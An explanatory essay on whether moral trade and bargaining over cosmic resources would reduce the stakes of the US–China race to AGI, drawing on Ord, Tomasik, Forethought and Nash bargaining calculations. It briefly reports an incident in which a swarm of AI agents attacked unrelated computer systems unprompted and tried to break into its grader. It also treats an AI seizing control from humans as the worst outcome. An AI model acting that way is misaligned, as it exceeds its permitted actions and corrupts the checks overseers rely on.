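# Moral trade and negotiated power-sharing: do they lower the stakes of who reaches AGI first?

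## The claim that bargaining lowers the stakes of the AGI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies and governments are competing to have it first, partly because they believe the first to build it might gain enough power to dictate terms to everyone else. One reply to this belief relies on moral trade and negotiated power-sharing. If several human parties still hold power when advanced AI arrives, and they want different things, they might divide the available resources so that each gets most of what it values. A party that came second would then lose much less than people who argue for racing suppose. The worst outcome would be an AI system taking control and leaving no human party able to decide anything.

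### The argument for racing

The argument starts with the possibility that AGI could do research on AI itself, so whoever has it might move quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. A rival only a few months behind could then fall too far behind to catch up in weapons, cyber operations and science. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all the others a "decisive strategic advantage". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways to get one. A superintelligence might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until the lab or state controlling it has a scientific lead that nobody can close.

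Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued on military grounds that the United States had to win the race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Senior officials now talk in similar terms. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Washington in September 2026 that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI, according to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026). Even some people who want to slow AI down accept part of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He explains why in an earlier passage, which Bauschard (2026) reproduces in *The Race to What?*. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run safety risks that American companies avoid, and thinks that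 even if those projects came through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily.

Officials and chief executives mostly talk about armies and economies. A smaller literature on the long-term future also includes cosmic resources in the stakes, meaning the matter and energy in the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. The paper *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) describes the fast spacecraft this would require, which could cross between galaxies, copy themselves from materials they find and carry out general instructions. If physics allows such craft, a single actor could start a wave of settlement that reaches every galaxy in its path. A party with a decisive strategic advantage on Earth might therefore decide how all those galaxies are used.

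The number of galaxies depends on the expansion of space, which carries distant ones out of reach. A signal sent from Earth now at the speed of light could never reach anything currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that the region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before rounding) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Divided equally among the roughly eight billion people alive today, that is more than two galaxies each.

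The estimate is an upper limit, and it assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. Reachable volume grows with the cube of a spacecraft's top speed, so a civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter. That would still be about 20 million galaxies, or one for every 400 people.

As of late 2026, the contenders are American and Chinese. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company in the race, only these two countries have well-resourced labs near the frontier, and the United States leads by several months or more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI among the American companies.

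With a prize that large, a contender may accept some danger to reach AGI first. The main danger is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and, in the worst case, takes control from all humans. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a milder case, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being told to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic harm.

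Competition makes this danger harder to manage. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. A second article from the Lowy Institute, on why nuclear deterrence will not stop an AGI arms race, argues that Washington and Beijing may both know the technology is unsafe, yet each may still launch an unfinished system because it fears the other's system more than its own. This could happen even if being first brought no real advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, attributes an all-out race to states' expectation that the first to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

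Someone can accept all this and still care a great deal about safety. For any one party, the stakes of the race are the difference between how good the future would be if that party won and if a human rival did. The larger the difference, the more risk of misalignment the party might accept for a better chance of winning.

Critics have mostly attacked the step from a lead to dominance. Bauschard asks how a better model becomes military control when drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and when one country may lead in models while another leads in robotics. Anthropic wants an American lead but thinks the word "race" misleads people into expecting a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. The argument from bargaining is about a later step, namely how much the others would lose if one party did get well ahead. Bargaining can reduce that loss only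 if the leader's dominance is incomplete, or if a deal was already in place and the leader keeps to it.

### What a bargain consists of

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example of how someone with a small share of the world's wealth can get nearly all of what he wants. A multimillionaire wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Some museums and sentimental owners will not sell, but most other owners would rather have his money. He buys most of these coins, and everyone who sold to him is glad they did.

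Suppose that in one of those sales the owner would part with a coin for anything above $400 and the collector would pay anything up to $1,000. If they cannot agree, the owner keeps the coin and the collector keeps his money. This no-deal outcome is called the disagreement point. Any price between $400 and $1,000 would leave both better off. The $600 difference is the surplus, the amount left to divide after each party has received just enough to prefer the deal to no deal.

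If a second buyer offers the owner $700, the owner will no longer accept less, so the surplus from a sale to the collector falls to $300, even though both men value the coin as much as before. A lead in AI could work similarly, because a state that would do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms. Anthropic reasons along these lines when it calls an American lead a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states. So a party that fully expects to bargain may still want to be ahead when the bargaining starts. Forethought makes the more general point that the outcome of bargaining depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what would happen if the talks failed.

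### The reply in five premises

Bargaining lowers the stakes only if five things are true, at least to a fair degree. Forethought's essay is relevant to all of them except the one about misaligned AI, although MacAskill and Moorhouse were asking how good the future is likely to be, not whether anyone should race.

1. Several human parties keep some power. A party that can neither offer nor withhold anything has no way to bargain. Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future through trade, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. The evidence to look at is game-theory models of the race, together with the historical record of how rivals and victors have divided power.

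2. Their values differ in ways that allow gains. Forethought imagines a majority with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they hoped for. This is a moral trade, an exchange that each party judges to make the world better by its own moral view. It works because the majority's values are satiable, which means that a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. Gains are harder to find between parties with linear values, on which twice the resources is always twice as good. Philosophical argument and calculation bear on this premise, and so does evidence about what people actually value.

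3. They can find a deal. Somebody has to notice that a trade is possible, the parties have to settle on terms, and all of them have to be willing to trade at all. Forethought expects superintelligent delegates to make the search cheap. It also warns that under majority rule the majority might ban the very things a minority values most. Bargaining theory deals with the terms. Whether people will trade on what they hold sacred is a question for experiments and surveys.

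4. The deal holds. A promise to share costs little while the outcome is open and a great deal once the promiser has won. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help later trades more than a promise made before such contracts exist. Threats belong here too, since a party that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to do something terrible unless others pay. Bargaining theory and the history of treaties are the places to look.

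5. A misaligned AI would offer no comparable deal. Human rivals need things from one another, and each has some idea of what the other wants. An AI system that had already taken control might want nothing that people could supply, and might have no reason to keep an agreement with them. The premise does not require that such a system would leave people nothing at all, only that they could expect far less from it than from a human winner. Written scenarios and research on how AI systems acquire goals bear on this, as do estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is.

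If a human rival reaches AGI first, the other party loses less when it keeps more power, when the two parties' values differ more in ways that allow trade, and when they can more reliably make and keep a deal. If a deal would leave the losing party with nine-tenths of what it would have had by winning, being first justifies little extra risk of misalignment, but if it would leave only a tenth, the argument for racing is almost as strong as it would be without bargaining.

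### Three routes to a shared outcome

Resources could end up divided among several parties in three different ways, and evidence that one works may not be evidence that the others do.

Governments or companies could strike a deal before anyone has won, while each has reason to accept a guaranteed share because it might still lose and the others can still obstruct it. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues for acting this early because the first state or coalition to field a dominant AGI would threaten all the others, through coercion or an accidental loss of control. It proposes that nations start with achievable steps in cooperation and strengthen them over time. Present diplomacy is much narrower. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and the last step of his plan is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far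 as possible. The hotline deals with accidents and the plan with the pace of development, so neither would give the loser of the race a share of anything.

Trade could also happen after the race, between parties that still hold power. This is Forethought's main case, and it requires no prior treaty, only that each party securely holds something others want. One group might value nearby star systems more, while another doesn't care about distance. An impatient group could take resources early and leave more for a patient one. A cautious group could leave a distant galaxy, which aliens may already have settled, to a group that minds the risk less. The division of power after the race is the disagreement point for all these trades, meaning what each party keeps if no deal is made, so a party that emerges with very little has little to trade.

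A single winner could also share power out of goodwill. There would be no bargaining, because the others would have nothing the winner needs, so the result would depend entirely on the winner's values. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. They disagree, partly because they doubt that abundance makes people altruistic. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill observes that billionaires give away a barely larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does. Goodwill needs no enforcement while it lasts, but if the winner or a successor decides to stop sharing, the other parties have no remedy.

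## The philosophical case: how people with opposed values can both gain

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosophy paper that introduced the idea, opens with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Each finds the other frustrating, since Paul could easily give up meat and Victoria could give more than the roughly $100 a year she already sends to poverty charities. So they agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. By changing his diet, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

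A trade can also work between people who, unlike Victoria and Paul, want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The charities would spend the money on opposite sides of the same bill, so the donations would roughly cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher both think well of Oxfam, so they give it the $2,000 instead. This can work even if they disagree about how effective the two campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two donations together to do as much good as $500 spent unopposed on their own cause. Each should take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar spent unopposed on that cause.

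This works because Rebecca and Christopher disagree about guns but agree about something else. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that polarisation removes such common ground. If opinions on religion, climate and vaccination all line up with party, as he describes, opponents run out of causes they both support. Rivals for AGI could end up in the same position if each hated every use of resources that the other liked.

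Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign may both think they have improved the world, but he counts this as ordinary trade because it arises from their charities' different needs. His definition also covers mixed cases, such as Victoria paying strangers to stop eating meat, where she would gain morally and they would gain money. He calls a moral trade pure when both sides think the result is morally better.

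Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly. A Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's holy days trade because of their religions, but neither minds what the other does on those days, and each benefits from the other being different. Victoria, by contrast, would rather Paul cared about animals in the first place, and the trade gets her only part of what she wants. The exception is a group in which each person cares about one issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. Without transaction costs, they would all do as well by trading as if they had agreed from the start. Most people care about more than one issue, so a moral trade will usually leave both sides with some reason to wish they had won instead.

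### Duties, virtues and outcomes

Moral trade suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and mostly don't care who brings about a good result. Someone who believes in strict duties can accept fewer trades. A person who thinks eating meat is forbidden can't agree to eat some in return for ten other people giving it up. Ord replies that many trades, including all his examples, don't require anyone to do anything they consider forbidden.

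A follower of Kant may also object that Victoria's gift to the poor has no moral worth if she gives only because of a bargain. Ord answers that persuading her might still have moral worth for Paul. He also finds it hard to believe that a moral theory would imply that a world where poor people get help is no better. And societies already use the threat of prison to deter murder, without worrying much that some people refrain for the wrong reason. Pelc adds that a Kantian might approve of the exchange itself, because the other person enters it freely and it respects their reason.

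Virtue ethicists, who care most about character, might doubt that it is compassionate to strike a deal with a friend over his diet. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. After a few years of vegetarian dinners, Paul might grow more compassionate, but he might equally come to see them as only his side of the deal.

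Strict duties can even make someone a better trading partner. If nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, a person who believes in keeping promises will still keep her side, while a consequentialist will usually think it wrong to do so. This complicates bargains over the cosmos, because the total utilitarians who would most want the distant galaxies are consequentialists, and others may hesitate to trust them to keep a deal.

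### Trust

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust and thinks people can mostly solve it by ordinary means. Friends can take each other's word, while strangers can ask for donation receipts at the end of the tax year and stop keeping their side of the deal if the other person has stopped. Strangers can also each put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal.

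A small model by Pelc shows why they might need to. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 for their party, and agree to give it to public parks instead. Each donor values a dollar to their own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to parks at α. If both give to their parties, the effects cancel and each donor gets 0. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α. A donor who cheats while the other keeps the deal gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α if γ is greater than α. So a donor who cares more about the party than about parks does best by cheating, and people who were planning to give to a party probably do care more about it.

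Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which he may not know himself. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and offers fewer solutions for it, because no contract can cover what would have happened without the deal. He suggests short deals of a year or so between friends or people whose sincerity is well known. *Counterfactual Trust*, a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, adds that a gift to a compromise charity may fill a gap that other donors would have filled, and those donors can then spend their money on something the giver dislikes.

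Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, because nobody thinks a greengrocer would have given the vegetables away. A bargain between rivals for AGI would probably be more like ordinary trade than like Victoria and Paul's deal, because neither rival would expect the other to give up galaxies for nothing.

Organised moral trade has a short record. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters swap votes across states. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, and in return a Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Gore. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations and send the matched money to charity, but it never made a trade. Ord attributed this to unresolved legal questions, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the scheme. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved it,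 but that the project needed an estimated $2 million and ran out of funds.

### A compromise between rivals for AGI

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applied similar reasoning to the AGI race in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013, last revised 2018). He imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most habitats. Whichever side gets AGI first will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so racing has an expected value of 50 for each.

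The welfarists could instead offer to eliminate 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot or simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. If the ecologists think this is about 60 percent as good as winning, each side gets 60 for certain instead of a coin toss worth 50 on average.

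Tomasik then gives the ecologists an 80 percent chance of winning. He assumes that if the welfarists get w, the best available deal gives the ecologists 100 − w²/100. The welfarists will refuse anything below 20 and the ecologists anything below 80, because they expect that much from fighting on. Many deals satisfy both. To choose one, he uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they expect from fighting on. If w is 30, the ecologists get 91, the gains are 10 and 11, and the product is 110. If w is 34, the ecologists get about 88, the gains are 14 and about 8.4, and the product is about 118, which is close to the maximum.

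Both sides do better by bargaining than by fighting, but being stronger before the deal is still worth almost as much as it would be in a fight. On the same curve with even odds, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 points. Raising their chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent is worth 27 points to them if they expect to bargain, compared with 30 if they expect to fight. Each side therefore has a strong reason to improve its position until both have signed a deal that will hold, after which neither needs to win. But each also has more to lose from a misaligned AI, because even the weaker side can now expect 34 points rather than 20.

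The gains also depend on how much each side values extra resources. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself needs very little matter, so a guaranteed share insures her against getting nothing. But someone who thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable would rather gamble. If M is all the matter available, half of it is worth (M/2)² = M²/4 to him, while a coin toss for all of it has an expected value of M²/2. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

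People with linear values fall in between. If a paperclip maker has twice the power of a staple maker, and neither cares about the other's product, both are indifferent between a guaranteed two-to-one split of resources and a winner-take-all contest with two-to-one odds. They can still gain from trade if they need different raw materials. They can also gain if someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, because the staple maker can then offer to include paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources.

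### What people would still have to trade

Some reasons to trade would fade as technology matured. Investors trade today partly because they make different forecasts, and superintelligent advisers would probably bring those forecasts closer together. Forethought expects people to still differ over location, timing, risk and the kinds of resources they want. One group might want rocky planets warm enough to live on, while another wants to leave the most beautiful parts of the cosmos untouched. Better technology would not remove these differences, because they concern what people value.

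In trades like these, each party gets its own share of the resources. A hybrid good scores highly on both parties' moral views, so both can use the same share. Suppose hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom. If they split the galaxies evenly, the hedonists might fill their half with happy beings who understand very little, and the other group might fill its half with wise beings who feel very little. Each group would get half of what it wanted. If they instead created one society whose members were both very blissful and very wise, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when a single use of resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the ideal use on one view is mostly worthless on the other.

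No one knows whether bliss and wisdom would interfere with each other, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that hybrids will help much when both views are linear, because each view's ideal use of matter is likely to be very specific. Similar views don't necessarily combine well either. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, and no act of worship will satisfy both. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other.

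If two parties have linear values and equal shares, each gets half of its possible maximum without a deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect hybrid can therefore at most double what each party gets. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

A party with a small share could gain much more. If it held 1 percent of resources and found a near-perfect hybrid, it could go from 1 percent of its ideal to almost all of it, and its rival would give up almost nothing by agreeing. Losing the race could therefore be much less bad if such a hybrid exists.

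Forethought is more hopeful about moral public goods. These are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and all of them benefit no matter who pays. People who each prefer a project of their own may all do better if everyone funds the shared good instead. The gains grow with the number of people who hold resources, so two surviving rivals would gain little. In a large group, though, everyone is tempted to let the others pay.

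### Unjust starting points

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Ord plots the options open to two people on a graph and rules out any that either person likes less than the disagreement point, which he calls the default. The method takes the default as given, however it came about. Tomasik accepts this. He thinks compromises have to favour the powerful. In his example, the ecologists get 88 because they are four times as likely to win, and they would still get 88 if they had stolen the technology that put them ahead.

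He also imagines a farmer who believes in slavery. A compromise with this farmer would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because opponents of slavery hold nearly all the power. But in a society where slaveholders held that power, the same method would produce a compromise mostly in favour of slavery.

Differences in wealth can have a similar but milder effect. Norway pays Brazil through the Amazon Fund to keep rainforest standing. Pelc suggests that both countries may value the forest, but that Brazil, being poorer, will give up more of it for economic development. A poorer country may also accept less money for a moral concession than a rich one would.

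A defender of moral trade can reply that refusing to trade wouldn't undo any of this. The weaker party is better off with the deal and can still object to the starting point. This reply seems right for a single purchase, but a permanent division of the galaxies would make the starting shares permanent too.

Parties may also make the default worse on purpose. Ord mentions someone who takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop making such offers if the offers do more harm than good, although outright extortion is a more serious problem.

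### Misstated values

A bargainer can often get better terms by lying about what it wants. *Lying in negotiations*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, considers two parties that have agreed on a rule for choosing a deal, such as Nash's. One is honest, and the other knows what the honest party wants. The liar picks its favourite outcome among those the rule could produce, then claims values that would make the rule select it. Under Nash's rule, the liar can choose any outcome that the honest party prefers to no deal. In the 80–20 example, lying ecologists could leave honest welfarists with barely more than 20 and take almost 96 for themselves, instead of 88.

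Parties with satiable values have a particular reason to lie. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) reviews results for bargaining when everyone knows how each party ranks the outcomes, but not how strongly it prefers one to another. Under Nash's rule, each party then does best to understate how quickly extra resources lose their value to it, whatever the other party does. If they are dividing a single good, they end up splitting it equally. So a majority that was nearly content with the Milky Way could claim to value every galaxy equally and get half of them. It would have little use for most of those galaxies, and the total utilitarians would lose about half of what an honest deal would have given them.

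Lying doesn't have to ruin a bargain. Kıbrıs also studies trades in several goods where every party may lie, and finds that some of the stable outcomes match what a competitive market would produce from the same starting holdings, given the parties' true preferences. Armstrong's post suggests practical defences, such as hiding one's own values, dealing with many partners at once, or studying the other side's history and even its code. Reading code could become a serious option if AI systems do the negotiating. The only rules Armstrong found that give liars no advantage are variants of choosing one party at random to decide everything, and these give up most of the gains from trade.

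### Those with no seat at the table

Even an honest bargain between equals guarantees only that the parties approve of it. Ord accepts that a trade could make the world worse by other people's values, or by the correct moral view, if there is one. He doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits. If people of all views trade, most of them should also gain from trades they took no part in. And if people's moral views cluster near the truth, satisfying those views more fully should usually make the world morally better.

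These replies suit a market with many traders. After an AGI race there might be only two or three, and they could easily all overlook the same thing. Forethought observes that many past victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and organising. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do that. Nor could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude, or people who will exist only if someone chooses to create them.

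Someone with a seat in the negotiations could bargain for those without one. If most people merely cared little about digital minds, a minority that cared a lot might secure better treatment for them by giving up fairly little. Tomasik imagines people who care about suffering giving up stars so that others will switch to slightly less efficient algorithms that cause none. But these advocates also make concessions on behalf of those they represent. The compromise between Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, for example, would leave 40 percent of the suffering wild animals as they are.

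## Calculations: how much value a division of cosmic resources recovers

Dividing the cosmos works best when one side wants little of it. If the majority in Forethought's example keeps only the Milky Way, the total utilitarians give up about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had. The majority also gives up almost nothing, because its utopia needs much less than a galaxy. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" that fits inside the solar system.

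Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered a similar split between people and digital minds, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*. Digital minds would get nearly all the resources, and people would get a small share of a much larger total, since a world full of digital minds would produce far more than one without them. Both sides might find that acceptable.

Rivals for AGI may have less compatible goals. If both want as much as they can get, the value of a share depends on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to its owner.

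### What half of everything is worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China compete for 10,000 units of resources. The winner takes them all and the loser ends up with 1. If they agree to share equally before anyone knows who will win, each gets 5,000. The table compares the even split with a fair coin toss for everything, showing the value of each as a percentage of what a party would get from all 10,000 units.

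| Type of values | Half of the resources for certain | Fair coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable (complete at 100 units) | 100% | about 50% |
| Logarithmic | 92.5% | 50% |
| Linear | 50% | about 50% |

The satiable party in this example wants only 100 units, so half of the total is fifty times what it needs. The coin toss is still a bad prospect for it, because losing would leave it with 1 unit, or 1 percent of what it wants. If 1 unit were enough, it would not mind losing the race.

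A party with logarithmic values gains the same amount of value every time its resources grow tenfold. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four of these steps, and going from 1 to 5,000 takes about 3.7, so half the resources provide log 5,000 / log 10,000, or 92.5 percent, of the maximum value. The coin toss yields either four steps or none, an average of two, so it is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. Forethought points out that the even split offers fifty times that many units.

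For a party with linear values the two columns match, so it gains nothing by sharing instead of gambling.

If an even split were already in place, breaking it and taking everything would gain the satiable party nothing, the logarithmic party 7.5 percentage points and the linear party 50. A secure deal therefore removes most of the reason to want total victory for the satiable and logarithmic parties, but only half of it for the linear one.

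The 92.5 percent depends on the numbers in the example. If the prize were 20 billion galaxies and the loser kept one, half the galaxies would give a party with logarithmic values about 97 percent of its maximum, because halving subtracts a fixed amount of logarithmic value, which is a smaller fraction of a larger total. With 10,000 units to divide, the same party would get 75 percent of its maximum from a tenth of them and 50 percent from a hundredth. A party with linear values would get 10 percent and 1 percent.

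The loser's share without a deal also matters. If losing left a logarithmic party with 100 units instead of 1, it would already have half of its maximum value without a deal. Losing the race would be less bad, but a deal would also add less.

Forethought assumes that both governments value resources logarithmically, meaning that they care about the order of magnitude of what they control. This assumption hasn't been tested directly, since no government has had to choose between half the galaxies and all of them.

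### Why linear values are the hard case

If two linear parties have equal shares, a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each of them has. For rivals in a race, that would give the loser everything it could have hoped for from winning. But a hybrid good helps both parties only if it scores above 50 percent on each view. One that scored 60 percent on each would raise both parties from 50 to 60, while one that scored 40 percent would leave them worse off than keeping their halves.

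With a hundred equal parties, a hybrid only has to score above 1 percent on each party's view. If it scored 5 percent on all hundred views, every party would do five times better than with its own share alone. But each would still get only a twentieth of what it would get by winning everything, so a large gain from trade doesn't necessarily make losing the race much less bad.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to doubt that good hybrids exist. On a linear view, the value of the cosmos is the sum of the values of its parts. Some arrangement of matter must give the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. They think the best arrangements are probably far better than nearly all others, much as a few scientific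 papers collect far more citations than the rest. If so, altering the best arrangement to suit someone else's values would usually destroy most of its value.

Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. In one survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is some evidence about how humans remember experiences, but much weaker evidence about what engineered minds could feel. It also doesn't show whether the best arrangement on one view would be poor on another.

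Sharing a moral theory might not help much. Two classical utilitarians could agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant or what size of brain produces pleasure most efficiently. Forethought expects such disagreements to persist after reflection if there are no objective moral facts. Each utilitarian could then regard most of the other's galaxies as wasted.

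### Why linear values may become more common

Few people today would say a second galaxy is as good as the first, and most have never had reason to think about it. Forethought gives two reasons to expect more linear values later.

One is wealth. People usually buy what they need most first, then spend additional money on wants that take more to satisfy. After AGI, decision-makers could be millions or billions of times richer than today's. Even a weak linear preference could then determine nearly all of their spending, because their other wants would already be satisfied.

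The preference need not be moral. Someone might consider 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect coins. Someone else might want more galaxy-sized art than her rival has. If her rival also wants more than she has, no division can satisfy both.

The other reason is that people with superintelligent advisers may, on reflection, find arguments for linear values persuasive. Forethought mentions one that starts from the idea that the value of helping people here shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies or lived in the distant past. Given some standard technical assumptions, only views that are linear in population size satisfy this condition. Another argument applies even if the value of the whole universe has a ceiling. Humanity can probably affect only a tiny part of the universe, and a very short piece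 of a curve is almost straight, so someone who accepts the ceiling would still treat each additional galaxy as worth about as much as the last.

People with linear values might also accumulate resources through trade. They would be more willing than people with quickly satisfied wants to give up a safe star near Earth for a larger region that aliens may already occupy. Forethought expects people with quickly satisfied wants to sell most of what they own to those with linear values.

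This favors bargaining early. If people bargained under Nash's rule today, some might get most of what they want by meeting needs that are quickly satisfied. Once they are very rich, they would have only their linear wants left to bargain over, which Forethought notes are much harder to satisfy.

Present-day wealth is a poor guide to how far this shift will go. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. This suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people devote most of their income to altruism, but it is weak evidence of how they would spend a galaxy on themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists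 would still make up only about one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies.

### Moral public goods

Large groups with linear values may gain more from moral public goods than from hybrids. Milton Friedman described the basic problem in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited from its relief no matter who paid, so he might give only if others did too. Forethought quotes this passage and applies the idea to galaxies.

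Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which Forethought calls "self-sims", or with "consensium". Consensium is whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares, perhaps a civilisation of happy, flourishing people. Each owner values her own self-sims a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and places no value on anyone else's self-sims.

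Without a deal, she makes self-sims. If all the owners agree to make consensium instead, she loses one galaxy of something she values at 1,000 and gains a million galaxies of something she values at 1, so she ends up with a thousand times as much value. The deal is worth making only if there are more than a thousand owners, so two people who each owned half the cosmos would still make self-sims.

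A second example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. It adds basic goods such as food and shelter, which quickly lose their value as a person gets more of them. Person i's utility is

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is her spending on basics, yᵢ is her spending on self-sims, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. She values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. Forethought compares three ways of holding the money.

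| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once someone has spent $x on basics, another dollar there adds 1/(2√x) in value, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. A dictator therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims. People with equal shares have $10,000 each, and without coordination they also spend $400 on basics and the remaining $9,600 on self-sims.

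With coordination, when one person agrees to give a dollar to consensium, everyone else does too, so her dollar results in $10 billion of spending. To her this is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. Each person now spends $100 on basics, the point at which consensium becomes the better purchase, and the other $9,900 on consensium. By the formula, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

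If the 10 billion people were split into two equal blocs that each coordinated only internally, the gain would disappear. A dollar from every member of one bloc would add only $5 billion of consensium, worth 0.025 to each member, the same as spending that dollar on self-sims. Two rival powers that split the cosmos might therefore also have to cooperate on shared goods, although this depends on how strongly people prefer their private projects. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value those projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions.

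These gains are small compared with what a dictator could get. Each of the million galaxy owners does a thousand times better with the deal than without it, but a dictator who filled all million galaxies with copies of herself would do a thousand times better than that. In the second example, the dictator's utility is 2.5 trillion, compared with 505 for each person in the coordinated world. A person with these preferences and a serious chance of ruling alone would still want to race.

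Hardly anyone has such a chance. For everyone else in the model, a dictator from their own country would be no better than a foreign one, because neither would spend resources on anything they value. They should care more about whether power stays widely held than about which country builds AGI first.

#### Free-riding and taxes

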